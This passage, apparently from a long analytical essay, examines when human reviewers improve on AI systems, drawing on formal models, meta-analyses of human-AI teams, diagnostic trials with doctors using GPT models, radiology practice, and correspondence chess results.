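The team beats the algorithm only when the differences are larger. Its performance also depends on which cases the doctors trust the algorithm with. In another version with the smaller differences, they rely on themselves mostly for type 1 and on the algorithm mostly for type 2, and the team's loss is 0.79, higher than that of the doctors or the algorithm alone.

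The team's loss in a regime is *a* + *w*(*h* − *a*), where *h* is the doctor's loss, *a* is the algorithm's and *w* is the weight on the doctor. The team beats the algorithm only if *w*(*h* − *a*) is negative on average over all cases. With the larger differences, *w*(*h* − *a*) is 0.25 × 0.95 for type 1 and 0.75 × (−0.45) for type 2, which average to −0.05. With a constant weight, the team can't beat both parties, because its average loss is always between theirs. If the algorithm is at least as good as the doctor in every regime, *h* − *a* is never negative, so no choice of weights lets the team beat the algorithm.

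Progress in AI can remove the doctor's advantage one regime at a time. If better tools cut the algorithm's loss on type 2 patients from 0.80 to 0.35, the doctor would no longer outperform it on any type. She might still do better on some small group of patients within a type, but smaller groups are harder to find, and she would again be looking for Gavenčiak's 0.1 per cent.

A combination that works overall can also leave some patients worse off. With the larger differences, type 2 patients have a loss of 0.46 with the team, compared with 0.35 with the doctor alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that whenever the team beats both parties, at least one group does no better than it would with the doctor alone.

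These results assume that the team's loss in each regime lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's. That is reasonable if the doctor picks one of the two answers, but if one estimate is too high and the other too low, their average can be more accurate than either.

### Making different mistakes

Suppose the biologist and the AI system forecast how large an effect an experiment will find. The system's forecasts are typically off by 1 unit and hers by 2. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the two forecasts with a fifth of the weight on hers cuts the average squared error by 20 per cent compared with the system alone. The laboratory can get this improvement without knowing which of her forecasts are good, but it needs to know roughly how much less accurate she is than the system, because weighting the two equally would raise the squared error by 25 per cent.

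The gain depends on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they move together perfectly. Her forecast should get positive weight only if the correlation is below the ratio of the system's typical error to hers, which is 0.5 here. If the system improves until its typical error is a tenth of hers, the limit falls to 0.1. Even if their errors are unrelated, including her forecast then reduces the squared error by only about 1 per cent.

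When the system and the reviewer give only yes-or-no answers, a weaker reviewer can't improve on the system, even if their errors are unrelated. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time and the reviewer 70 per cent, the system is right in about 79 per cent of their disagreements. Without a confidence level or some other clue to which of them is right, the laboratory should follow the system every time.

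Byun and Wilder study a forecaster who doesn't know exactly how accurate the AI is, and ask when using it is guaranteed to beat the person alone. If the AI's forecasts track the truth to at least some minimum degree, and its errors are unrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, a small weight on the AI is always safe. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires

γ < δ · *n*

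Here γ is the largest covariance that the two errors might have, δ is the smallest covariance that the AI's forecast might have with the truth, and *n* is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. Shared errors are therefore tolerable only if the AI is informative enough and the person is noisy enough. The same algebra applies when the laboratory starts from the AI's forecast and asks whether to add the biologist's.

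They then compared human forecasts with forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96. Some overlap is unavoidable because humans and AI both miss surprising events, but a correlation this high leaves little for either to correct in the other's forecasts. For 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was 0.22.

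On the survey experiments, people were much better forecasters than the AI. After the researchers had corrected the human forecasts for systematic bias, adding the AI's ordinary forecasts still reduced the squared error by about 3 per cent. Telling the AI to reason as a contrarian made its own forecasts worse, but doubled the reduction to about 6 per cent because its errors differed more from the human ones, with a correlation of −0.34. This was the only one of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks in which the correlation became negative, so prompting is not a dependable way to get different mistakes.

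A person's errors can also become less independent of the system's over time. If the biologist reads the system's answer before forming her own view, or uses the same model to check her reasoning, she may pick up its mistakes, and her agreement would then be weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

### The broken leg

The most intuitive reason to keep a person involved is that she may know something the system doesn't. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s, in work that was otherwise discouraging about human judgment. Behavioral Scientist's *Don’t Touch the Computer* recounts that he collected twenty comparisons between statistical methods and clinicians, on questions such as who would violate parole, and that the statistical method won or tied in all but one.

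Meehl nevertheless imagined a model that gives a 90 per cent chance that a man will go to the cinema on Friday night. Someone then learns that he is in hospital with a broken leg. She should overrule the model, because it has no variable for broken legs. She doesn't need to be better than the model at predicting cinema visits in general, because this one fact makes it almost certain that he won't go.

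People are too quick to treat a case as an exception. Behavioral Scientist describes an experiment in which participants predicted how well business students would do. Most participants didn't use an algorithm even though they had seen it predict better than they did, and they lost money as a result. The experimenters suggested that participants paid more attention to the algorithm's seemingly stupid mistakes than to their own more frequent ones. Someone who overrules a system because a case *feels* unusual has much weaker grounds than someone who knows a specific fact the system lacks, such as that a person has a broken leg.

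Peng and colleagues mention a method by Alur, Raghavan and Shah for testing whether a reviewer has extra information. The method finds groups of cases that an algorithm can't tell apart. If the biologist's answers still predict the truth within such a group, she knows something the algorithm has missed.

*The Actuary's Final Word* (Recht, 2025) places Meehl's book on the boundary between treating every case as unique and treating every case as a statistic. That boundary is less clear for a system that can read. A formula with a few variables can't account for a broken leg, but a language model can if it is given the hospital's note. Likewise, an AI agent that can open the maintenance log may find the faulty instrument before the biologist does. Her advantage is then limited to facts nobody has recorded, such as a colleague's remark that a sample smelled odd.

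Even then, having the missing fact doesn't show that she should have the final say. She could tell the system about the instrument and let it redo the analysis. If it weighs evidence better than she does, that will usually work better than overruling it. Missing information is a good reason for her to work alongside the system, but it supports reviewing the finished work mainly when she recognises the problem only after seeing the result.

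A system may also lack information about what people want. A commenter on a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued that AI will eventually predict human behaviour well even in new situations, so arguments that depend on its ignorance of people will stop working. The biologist's wishes would still be the ones that count, but the system might need to ask her about them less often.

### A second AI as the reviewer

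*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions (2026)* notes that existing formal work on complementarity focuses on one person and one AI. A laboratory could also have a second AI system check the first, so the biologist's review is worth paying for only if it improves the work more than that system would for the same money.

In the forecasting example, she reduced the squared error by 20 per cent because her errors were unrelated to the system's. A second AI as accurate as the first would achieve the same reduction, with equal weights, if the correlation between the two systems' errors were 0.6, and a larger one if the correlation were lower. At 0.9, the reduction would be only 5 per cent. A copy of the first AI that makes the same mistakes would not reduce the error at all, however accurate it is.

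A second AI is also easier to study. The laboratory can run both systems on thousands of old analyses whose correct answers it already knows, and learn which to trust on which kind of case. It can't ask the biologist to redo that many. The laboratory would still need to learn this, because the no-free-lunch theorem applies to any number of parties, human or AI. One AI reviewer may improve the work while another that is just as accurate makes it worse, as Bui and Mai found with the two they tested.

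The biologist has the best chance of beating this alternative on mistakes that the available AI systems share, perhaps because they learned from the same flawed papers or because none of them can inspect the instrument. The laboratory is least likely to find these mistakes by comparing the systems, since they would all agree. To find out whether she catches them, it has to check some cases where she disagrees with the answer the systems share.

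## What do experiments find when people and AI work together?

*AutoAnalysis* reports averages of 0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy. On an exam where people's marks typically differ from the mean by about 10 points, the first average would mean that AI raised people's marks by about 5.3 points. The second would mean that, in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored about 3.5 points below the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

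Vaccaro and colleagues estimated the shortfall from only 54 experiments, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.52. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the estimate to 0.20. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. That often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although a statistical check for missing studies found none.

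AI agents did most of the work on this review, so their mistakes matter too. The authors checked the work themselves, and an agent built on a different family of models rechecked 30 papers at each step and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. By the rule Lijo uses for dropping review, finding no errors in 30 papers means that up to about one paper in ten could still contain errors. A better reason to trust the overall pattern is that the authors had already found it in 2024, in a conventional review of almost entirely different experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI.

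Neither average is a good guide to a particular job, because in both reviews more than 90 per cent of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance.

### Who is better at the task

A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone by at least 0.46 standard deviations on tasks that people did better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations on tasks that the AI did better.

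The same researchers also had people identify birds, using the interface from the hotel-review experiment and an equally accurate AI. On the hotel reviews, people were much less accurate than the AI, and people with AI were less accurate than the AI alone. On the birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with AI 90 per cent.

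Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the change from a gain to a loss can be explained without it. Synergy compares the combination with whichever of the two does better alone. Where people were better than the AI, synergy was the improvement over the person alone, which was 0.46. Where the AI was better, the improvement over the person alone was larger, at 0.74, and the combination fell short only because it was compared with the stronger AI. A better AI can therefore help a person more even as the person adds less to what the AI achieves alone.

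The newer experiments are less encouraging. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues again found a large improvement over people alone where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger. Being better than a generative AI system may therefore not be enough for a person to achieve synergy with it.

The kind of task also seems to matter. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations fell short by 0.27 when people chose from fixed options, but gained 0.19 when they created something, such as text or an image. The gain is based on only 34 results and the true effect could be zero, though the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work often combines a part that needs human insight with a routine part that AI can do as well or better.

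A simpler possible explanation is that combinations of people and AI do better at creation tasks mainly because the AI isn't yet far ahead of people there. In *AutoAnalysis*, the AI was clearly better than people at decision tasks but about as good as them at creation tasks. If that explanation is right, the combinations' advantage would shrink as AI gets better at creating things, even if people kept all their insight.

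Dividing the work between people and AI is the most promising change these reviews suggest. In the 2024 review, only four results came from experiments with a fixed division of labour. They averaged a gain of 0.22, but with so few results the true figure could have been anywhere from −0.42 to 0.87. *AutoAnalysis* has more such results, and finds better outcomes on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of a task. It treats this as a hypothesis to test, because it examined many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with divided work may also differ in other ways. The finding fits the distinction between working alongside a system and reviewing what it has finished.

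### Is the comparison fair to the team?

Comparing each team with the better of two measured scores makes teams look slightly worse than they are. Suppose that the person, the AI and the team would each get 70 per cent right in the long run, but an experiment measures each score with a random error of about 3 points. The higher of the person's score and the AI's will average about 71.7 per cent, because the comparison always picks the one that random error has favoured. The team will therefore appear to do 1.7 points worse, on average, even though all three are equally accurate. If people's scores have a spread of 15 points, this gap is about 0.11 on the scale that Vaccaro and colleagues use.

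That is a noticeable part of a shortfall of 0.35, but the distortion is this large only if the person and the AI are about equally good. If one is 10 points better, it will score higher almost every time and the distortion nearly disappears, so it can't explain much of the shortfall in experiments where the AI was clearly better. Where people were stronger, any distortion would make the measured gain of 0.46 too low.

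The comparison also assumes someone knew in advance which of the two would do better. The AI was equally accurate on birds and hotel reviews, so an organisation that tested only the AI wouldn't have known which task to leave to it.

A more serious objection is that participants had little chance to learn how to use the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical experiment was a single session with no practice. Participants made a median of 30 decisions and never found out which were right. Every experiment took place in a laboratory or online. Someone who has worked with a system for a year should know more about its weaknesses than these participants could.

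Ten of the 74 papers told participants the correct answers as they went along. Berger and colleagues estimate synergy at 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. They put the chance that synergy was higher with feedback at 84 per cent, but the difference could still be about zero.

The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 when people got feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so it may help only people who have been able to learn when the explanations are reliable. But the gain of 0.30 comes from only 24 results, and its range of uncertainty includes zero. No experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for some other reason.

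Berger and colleagues also looked at three datasets that recorded each decision in order. Participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, as long as they had useful signs of when to do so. This would reduce the shortfall, but following a better AI more closely only raises the team's score towards the AI's. To score higher than the AI, people also have to learn where it goes wrong.

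Feedback is also harder to get at work than in an experiment. The biologist may not find out for years, if ever, that an analysis was flawed. Her laboratory could give her some feedback by checking a sample of the cases where she disagreed with the system. It needs to do this anyway to find out whether her review helps.

### Doctors with language models

Most participants in these experiments were not professionals doing their own job. Trials with doctors are a better test of expertise, and several also measured how the AI performed alone.

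An early trial found almost no benefit from giving doctors GPT-4. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

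The comparison somewhat favoured the AI. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave it, whereas 9 of the 25 physicians with access to GPT-4 had used it at most once before. The scoring may also have favoured the AI because it writes out every point, while the physicians had an hour for up to six cases. Goh and colleagues add that clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case, which is a large part of diagnosis in practice. They warn against concluding that AI should diagnose patients without a physician.

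Researchers then tried to improve the collaboration. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues gave physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to reason through cases with them. Physicians scored 85 and 82 per cent in two versions of this arrangement, compared with 75 per cent using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, and 97 clinicians on difficult kidney cases. Clinicians without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2 per cent of cases, compared with 57.5 per cent for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1 per cent for GPT-5 alone.

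Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* that medical students using ChatGPT-4o named the right diagnosis more often than the model did alone.

| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead that people gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | About a tenth |
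| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | Half to two-thirds |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | Half |
| Roemer and colleagues | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% | All of it, and a little more |

The trials used different cases and scoring, so only the figures within a row are comparable. Still, they show that doctors can gain a good deal from AI, though in three of the four trials they would have scored higher by copying its answers. These gains are enough to revise the conclusion of the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) that AI hasn't improved doctors' open-ended diagnostic reasoning. The review based that conclusion on the trial by Goh and colleagues alone.

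In the kidney trial, clinicians lost ground because they resisted much of GPT-5's good advice as well as its bad advice. They gave their own answer, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then change their minds. In 178 responses, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but clinicians corrected only 85 of these. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a bad suggestion.

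Before seeing any suggestions, clinicians in the AI group were right in only 25.4 per cent of cases, compared with 37.2 per cent in the group without AI. They may have tried less hard because they knew that help was coming, or the groups may have differed by chance. The AI group's improvement from 25.4 to 57.5 per cent therefore probably overstates what GPT-5 added, and comparing the two groups gives a better estimate.

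All these trials used written cases, in which somebody had already gathered the relevant information. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models beat humans in only a third of direct comparisons. The models won less often when the task was more realistic and the clinicians were more experienced. The AI's large lead on written cases may therefore be partly due to the format.

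*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant in a simulation closer to a real consultation. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, who answered only what the doctor asked. In some, the assistant listened and suggested diagnoses and further questions. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. They had no other reference material in either condition, which probably made the assistant look more useful. One of the authors works for the company that makes it.

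Here the doctor does more than accept or reject an answer. The assistant can only work with what the patient says, which depends on the doctor's questions. An AI could take over the interview too, but testing it on a written case wouldn't show how well it interviews patients.

### How a team of students beat the AI

The rheumatology trial is the clearest case of synergy among these trials, and its numbers are detailed enough to see where the synergy came from. The 34 students in the AI group each diagnosed three written cases, first using ordinary resources such as Google, then again after consulting ChatGPT-4o. Another 34 students worked without AI.

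The counts below follow from the percentages that Roemer and colleagues report.

| Cases | Students without AI | ChatGPT-4o alone | Students with ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 19 of 34 | 6 of 34 | 18 of 34 |
| The other two cases | 14 of 68 | 67 of 68 | 61 of 68 |
| All three | 33 of 102 | 73 of 102 | 79 of 102 |

The students' whole lead over ChatGPT came from one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT usually diagnosed her with juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which begins in childhood. Many students knew this was wrong, and two of them asked ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their own, correct diagnosis. On the other two cases, ChatGPT was almost always right and the students did slightly worse.

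The team beat both the students and ChatGPT overall, but not in either row. It did so because each was strong where the other was weak, the situation Donahue and colleagues describe with their two types of patient. ChatGPT also reduced the students' advantage. In the AI group, 25 of the 34 students had the arthritis case right before consulting it, but only 18 did afterwards.

The students' lead over ChatGPT was six diagnoses out of 102, and Roemer and colleagues report no test of whether it could be due to chance. With only three cases, the result also depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Without the arthritis case, the students using AI would have done worse than the AI alone, as people did in other trials.

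In the same counts, ChatGPT was wrong 29 times, and the students ended up with the right answer in 14 of those cases, a detection rate of 48 per cent. It was right 73 times, and they ended up wrong in 8 of those cases, a false rejection rate of 11 per cent. If both kinds of mistake matter equally and we leave out the students' time, students with these rates improve on ChatGPT when it is wrong more than about 18.5 per cent of the time, and here it was wrong 28 per cent of the time. With a model that was wrong only 10 per cent of the time, they would have lowered its score by about 5 points. They also took longer, spending 505 seconds on a case compared with 287 for the students without AI.

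These rates may not carry over to other models, because nearly all the errors the students corrected were the same one. They also depend on how the AI presents its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Their accuracy was 5 points higher with a bare diagnosis from GPT-4 and 2.5 points higher with a list of five possible diagnoses, but both differences could be due to chance. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points.

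The list made radiologists worse at rejecting bad advice. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, they adopted it 63 to 80 per cent of the time with the list, but 25 to 31 per cent of the time with the other two formats. The leading diagnosis was also wrong more often in the list format, so the radiologists had more errors to catch. With only 20 cases, one or two unusual ones could account for part of the difference. Even so, a laboratory that measured its reviewers with one interface should measure them again after changing it.

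The timing of AI help can matter as well. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight sleep specialists looked for brief awakenings in overnight recordings. They counted the awakenings more accurately when the AI's help came afterwards, as a quality check, than when they had it from the start. They worked faster with help from the start, and most of them preferred it. An organisation that lets its staff choose when to use the AI may therefore end up with the less accurate arrangement.

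### When the person has extra information

In most of these experiments, people had no information that the AI lacked. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether extra information changes the results. They asked professional radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities in chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history is like the broken leg in Meehl's example because the AI didn't have it.

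The data cover 227 radiologists and 324 X-rays. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reanalyses part of the data, reports that 159 of the radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each of the four conditions. Because the same people worked in every condition, differences in skill between radiologists can't explain the results.

The clinical history improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions didn't. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and mistakenly treating them as independent of their own judgment.

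A radiologist can easily mistake the AI's agreement for independent evidence and become too confident. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of an abnormality before anyone looks at the X-ray, and the radiologist and the AI each put it at 70 per cent after looking. If their estimates rested on unrelated evidence, the two together would justify about 84 per cent. But if both estimates rest on the same faint shadow, the AI's agreement adds nothing and the answer is still 70 per cent.

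*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same reluctance to give AI advice enough weight in a separate experiment, and its reanalysis of the radiologists' data showed signs of the paper's other results. The clinicians in the kidney trial, who failed to adopt about half of GPT-5's useful corrections, seem to have had a similar problem. The students who gave up a correct diagnosis of arthritis gave AI advice too much weight. Because people can trust AI too little in some cases and too much in others, general advice to trust it more, or to trust it less, won't fix both problems.

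Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to assign some cases to the AI and others to a person, and only rarely to have a person decide with the AI's help. The person would then contribute by reading cases herself instead of reviewing the AI's answers. Under this arrangement, the biologist would analyse some experiments from the raw data without seeing what the system did. She would do fewer analyses, but she couldn't second-guess the system's good analyses or adopt its errors.

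This arrangement works only if people are better than the AI on some cases, and they seem to be. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compared radiologists with eight leading algorithms for detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The radiologists were no better on average, but they beat all eight algorithms on a large subset of patients. For two of the four other conditions in the study, at least two of the radiologists beat the algorithms on a sizeable minority of patients. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, and might have done better with the patients' histories. But the algorithms date from 2024 or earlier, so a hospital would have to repeat the comparison for the system it uses now.

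Somebody also has to decide which cases go to the radiologist and which go to the AI. A radiologist who sees the patient's history might notice that a case is unusual, but sorting the cases would take some of her time. The AI hasn't seen the history, so if it sorts the cases, it will miss some in which the history matters.

### Radiologists overruling AI in practice

Outside experiments, people can overrule an AI whenever they like, and researchers can see how often they do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows radiologists who read scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, before and after they got an AI system. The 187 radiologists in the data from the AI period agreed with the system 84.1 per cent of the time when it reported a clot and 97.2 per cent of the time when it reported none.

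The radiologists were thus much more likely to overrule the AI when it found a clot than when it found none. In the AI period, they diagnosed an embolism in about 12 per cent of scans on average. Combined with the agreement rates, this implies that they overruled the AI on roughly 4 per cent of all scans. It also implies that, because most scans are negative, more than half of those were still cases where they reported a clot and the AI had found none.

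The radiologists may help most on these scans, or do the most harm. Agreement rates can't show which, because they don't measure who was right. The average rate of positive diagnoses rose from 10.5 per cent before the AI to 12.1 per cent afterwards, but that could reflect better detection, more false alarms or a change in which radiologists and patients were in the data. To find out whether overruling the AI helps, a hospital would have to follow up the patients whose diagnoses were disputed, for example by asking independent specialists to read their scans.

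Breast cancer screening has better evidence about outcomes. Sánchez describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening with AI support. Screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, including those that screening had missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women) than with standard screening (1.76).

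The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Screening detected more cancers even though people did much less of the reading, which counts against the idea that each additional human check makes screening safer. But both groups in the trial included radiologists, so it can't show how much the remaining human readings added to what the AI would have found alone.

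## Did human players stop adding anything in chess?

Human contributions should be easier to measure in chess than in breast screening, because everyone agrees on the result of a game. Supporters of the augmentation thesis cite the two amateurs who won the 2005 tournament with three computers, but Kulveit and Hadshar list chess among the fields where AI no longer gains from human help.

### From León to unbeatable engines

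Kasparov first tried playing with a computer's help in 1998, in a match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, who could also consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov said this was because the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match can't show whether either man improved on his computer, because no computer played alone.

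The 2005 tournament, a "freestyle" event open to any mix of people and machines, did include that comparison. By Kasparov's account, the mixed teams beat even the strongest computers, including Hydra, a machine built specially for chess. This is evidence of synergy, but it comes from a single event, held when the best players and the best engines (chess-playing programs) were still fairly close in strength. Nastasio (2018) writes in *Talking modern correspondence chess* that by about 2005 no human could seriously threaten an engine.

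Kasparov concluded that a good process mattered more than a strong player. But software can take over parts of a process too. For example, a program can compare several engines and spend longer on positions where they disagree.

At normal playing speeds the question is largely settled, since an unaided grandmaster would now lose nearly every game to an engine. People still disagree about correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move.

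### Five days for each move

Correspondence players compete from home and send their moves through a server. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines, databases of earlier games, and tablebases, which give the correct result for any position with up to seven pieces. In a world championship final, they have 50 days for every ten moves. A final usually has 17 players who each play all the others once, making 136 games.

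The share of draws has risen enormously. The first eight rows below come from records kept by CCLA, the Correspondence Chess League of America.

| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 120 | 52 | 43.3% |
| 17th | 2002–07 | 136 | 77 | 56.6% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 136 | 101 | 74.3% |
| 27th | 2011–14 | 136 | 120 | 88.2% |
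| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 2019–22 | 136 | 121 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |

The count for the 33rd final comes from a contributor to *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, who gives 126 draws and no wins. The other ten games seem to have been Aleksandr Dronov's. According to the profile *Aleksandr Dronov*, the three-time champion died after drawing six of his 16 games, and the rest were forfeited. ICCF lists his game against Olaf Hesse as an ordinary win for Hesse after 47 moves, so forfeits in its results can look like wins on the board.

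Ten players, including Hesse, shared the title. If every other game was a draw, they were simply the ten who hadn't finished their games with Dronov when he died.

The same contributor counted 13 draws and no wins so far in the 34th final, and 136 draws and one win in the 2024 Candidates, the stage before the final.

### Where the wins came from

Seventeen games in the 32nd final had a winner. Steffen Bock lost 13 of them, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a post on Chess.com. A contributor to the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran a couple of Bock's losses through Stockfish, a leading engine, and found that the final positions were level. Bock seems to have given up on the tournament.

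That leaves four wins in 120 games. The new champion, Jon Edwards, gives the full results in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023). Four players tied for first place with 9 points out of 16, and each had beaten Bock and one other player. Edwards won the title on a tie-break, 68.25 to 68.

Edwards's other win was against Miroslav Michalek. In a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he writes that one of his wins came from a clerical error. This was presumably the Michalek game, since a contributor to the US Chess thread describes a win in which the loser gave away a piece in a roughly equal position. If so, one person with computers may have outplayed another in at most three games of the whole final.

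Human input sometimes makes play worse. *ELO rating* discusses a qualifying game in which Black captured with a knight and lost, although even the weak engine on Lichess immediately showed that only the queen capture was sound. One contributor took this as evidence that engines could still improve. Another replied that the player had interfered with the engine, which is more plausible unless he entered the wrong move.

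### Edwards's case for human planning

But Edwards thinks people still contribute. He told Carter (2023), in *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, that people are far better than computers at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place.

Edwards's main example from the final is his game against Sergey Osipov. He believed he could win if he forced Osipov to push a particular pawn three squares. He rearranged his pieces for 38 moves, with no captures or pawn moves by either side, until Osipov pushed that pawn one square. A game can end in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Edwards estimated that forcing the next push would take more than 50. He tried something else, and the game was drawn on move 119.

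Edwards thinks no computer would have found this manoeuvre. He may be right, since it goes far beyond what an engine can calculate move by move. But the game was drawn, so it doesn't show that his plan was better than an engine's play. An engine that moved its pieces back and forth without a plan might also have drawn.

Edwards's 2017 win against Evgeny Lobanov is better evidence. On move 12 he put a bishop on a square that engines had long rated as bad and people had long dismissed, because Black could then trap one of White's knights. He had seen that White could let the knight go, sacrifice the bishop on move 16 and win by force. His engine rated the plan as bad for days, but found the win once he made it analyse the position after the sacrifice. He suspects that engines stop examining lines that look lost early on.

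Edwards had written a book about this kind of bishop sacrifice, so he knew which lines to have the engine analyze. Wolff Morrow, a leading American player whom Nastasio interviewed, works similarly. He plays out the engine's suggestions, goes back to look for alternatives and has the engine analyze moves that neither he nor it had considered. Both men take part in the analysis instead of reviewing the engine's final choice.

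Edwards is less confident that this still works. He writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that neural-network engines changed everything, and that long manoeuvres like the one against Osipov may be the main hope left for human players.

### Would more computing power do as well?

Edwards denies that the best computer won the final. He has two servers that can evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, and says that even they are nowhere near powerful enough to choose the moves. His account is evidence against the view that a player would do better to leave the moves to the engine and put the effort into getting more computing power.

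But Edwards also blames the poor results of Russian players at a recent team championship mainly on sanctions, which he says keep them from getting powerful computers. He adds that this partly explains his own win over Lobanov, the reigning Russian champion. So by his own account, better hardware partly explains the win he uses as his best example of human insight.

Other players think hardware matters less. Morrow told Nastasio in 2018 that he was still using the computer he had owned since 2008, and he ranked ninth in the United States. A contributor to the US Chess thread argues that an engine doesn't play much better after ten hours than after ten minutes, whereas a person can. Nobody in the discussion offers a measurement to support these impressions.

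A program could do some of what Edwards did by hand against Lobanov, such as restarting the engine a few moves into lines it had rejected. But there are far too many rejected lines to search them all deeply, so his hint saved computing time. Under Gavenčiak's budget test, he was worth including only if that computing time would have cost more than his own.

### Why draws can't settle it

The contributor who counted the draws concludes that human players no longer make a difference. Edwards thinks the draws partly reflect how much time and skill the players put in. The draws are compatible with both views.

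Perfect play probably leads to a draw. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that all experts of his day accepted this, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). A small advantage is therefore usually not enough to win. A contributor to *ELO rating* says that strong engines win about half of the games that start with an advantage of roughly one pawn, but draw almost all that start with an advantage of 0.8 pawns, so a person could have an idea worth half a pawn and still draw.

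Even a large improvement would be hard to detect from results. Suppose an engine alone loses 2 per cent of its games and a person working with it loses 1 per cent. Each would have to play about 2,300 games to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, whereas a finalist plays 16.

Both sides in these games have human help. If two players each improve on their engines by the same amount, their contributions cancel out and the game is likely to be a draw, as it would be if neither had contributed anything.

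The draws also don't prove that the players have reached perfection, since two people using similar engines may miss the same winning move. In 2017, while about nine in ten games in the 29th world final were ending in draws, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish by 28 wins to none in a 100-game match. Those games were much faster than the final's, and Morrow thought the conditions favoured AlphaZero. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about taking frequent draws as a sign that engines miss nothing.

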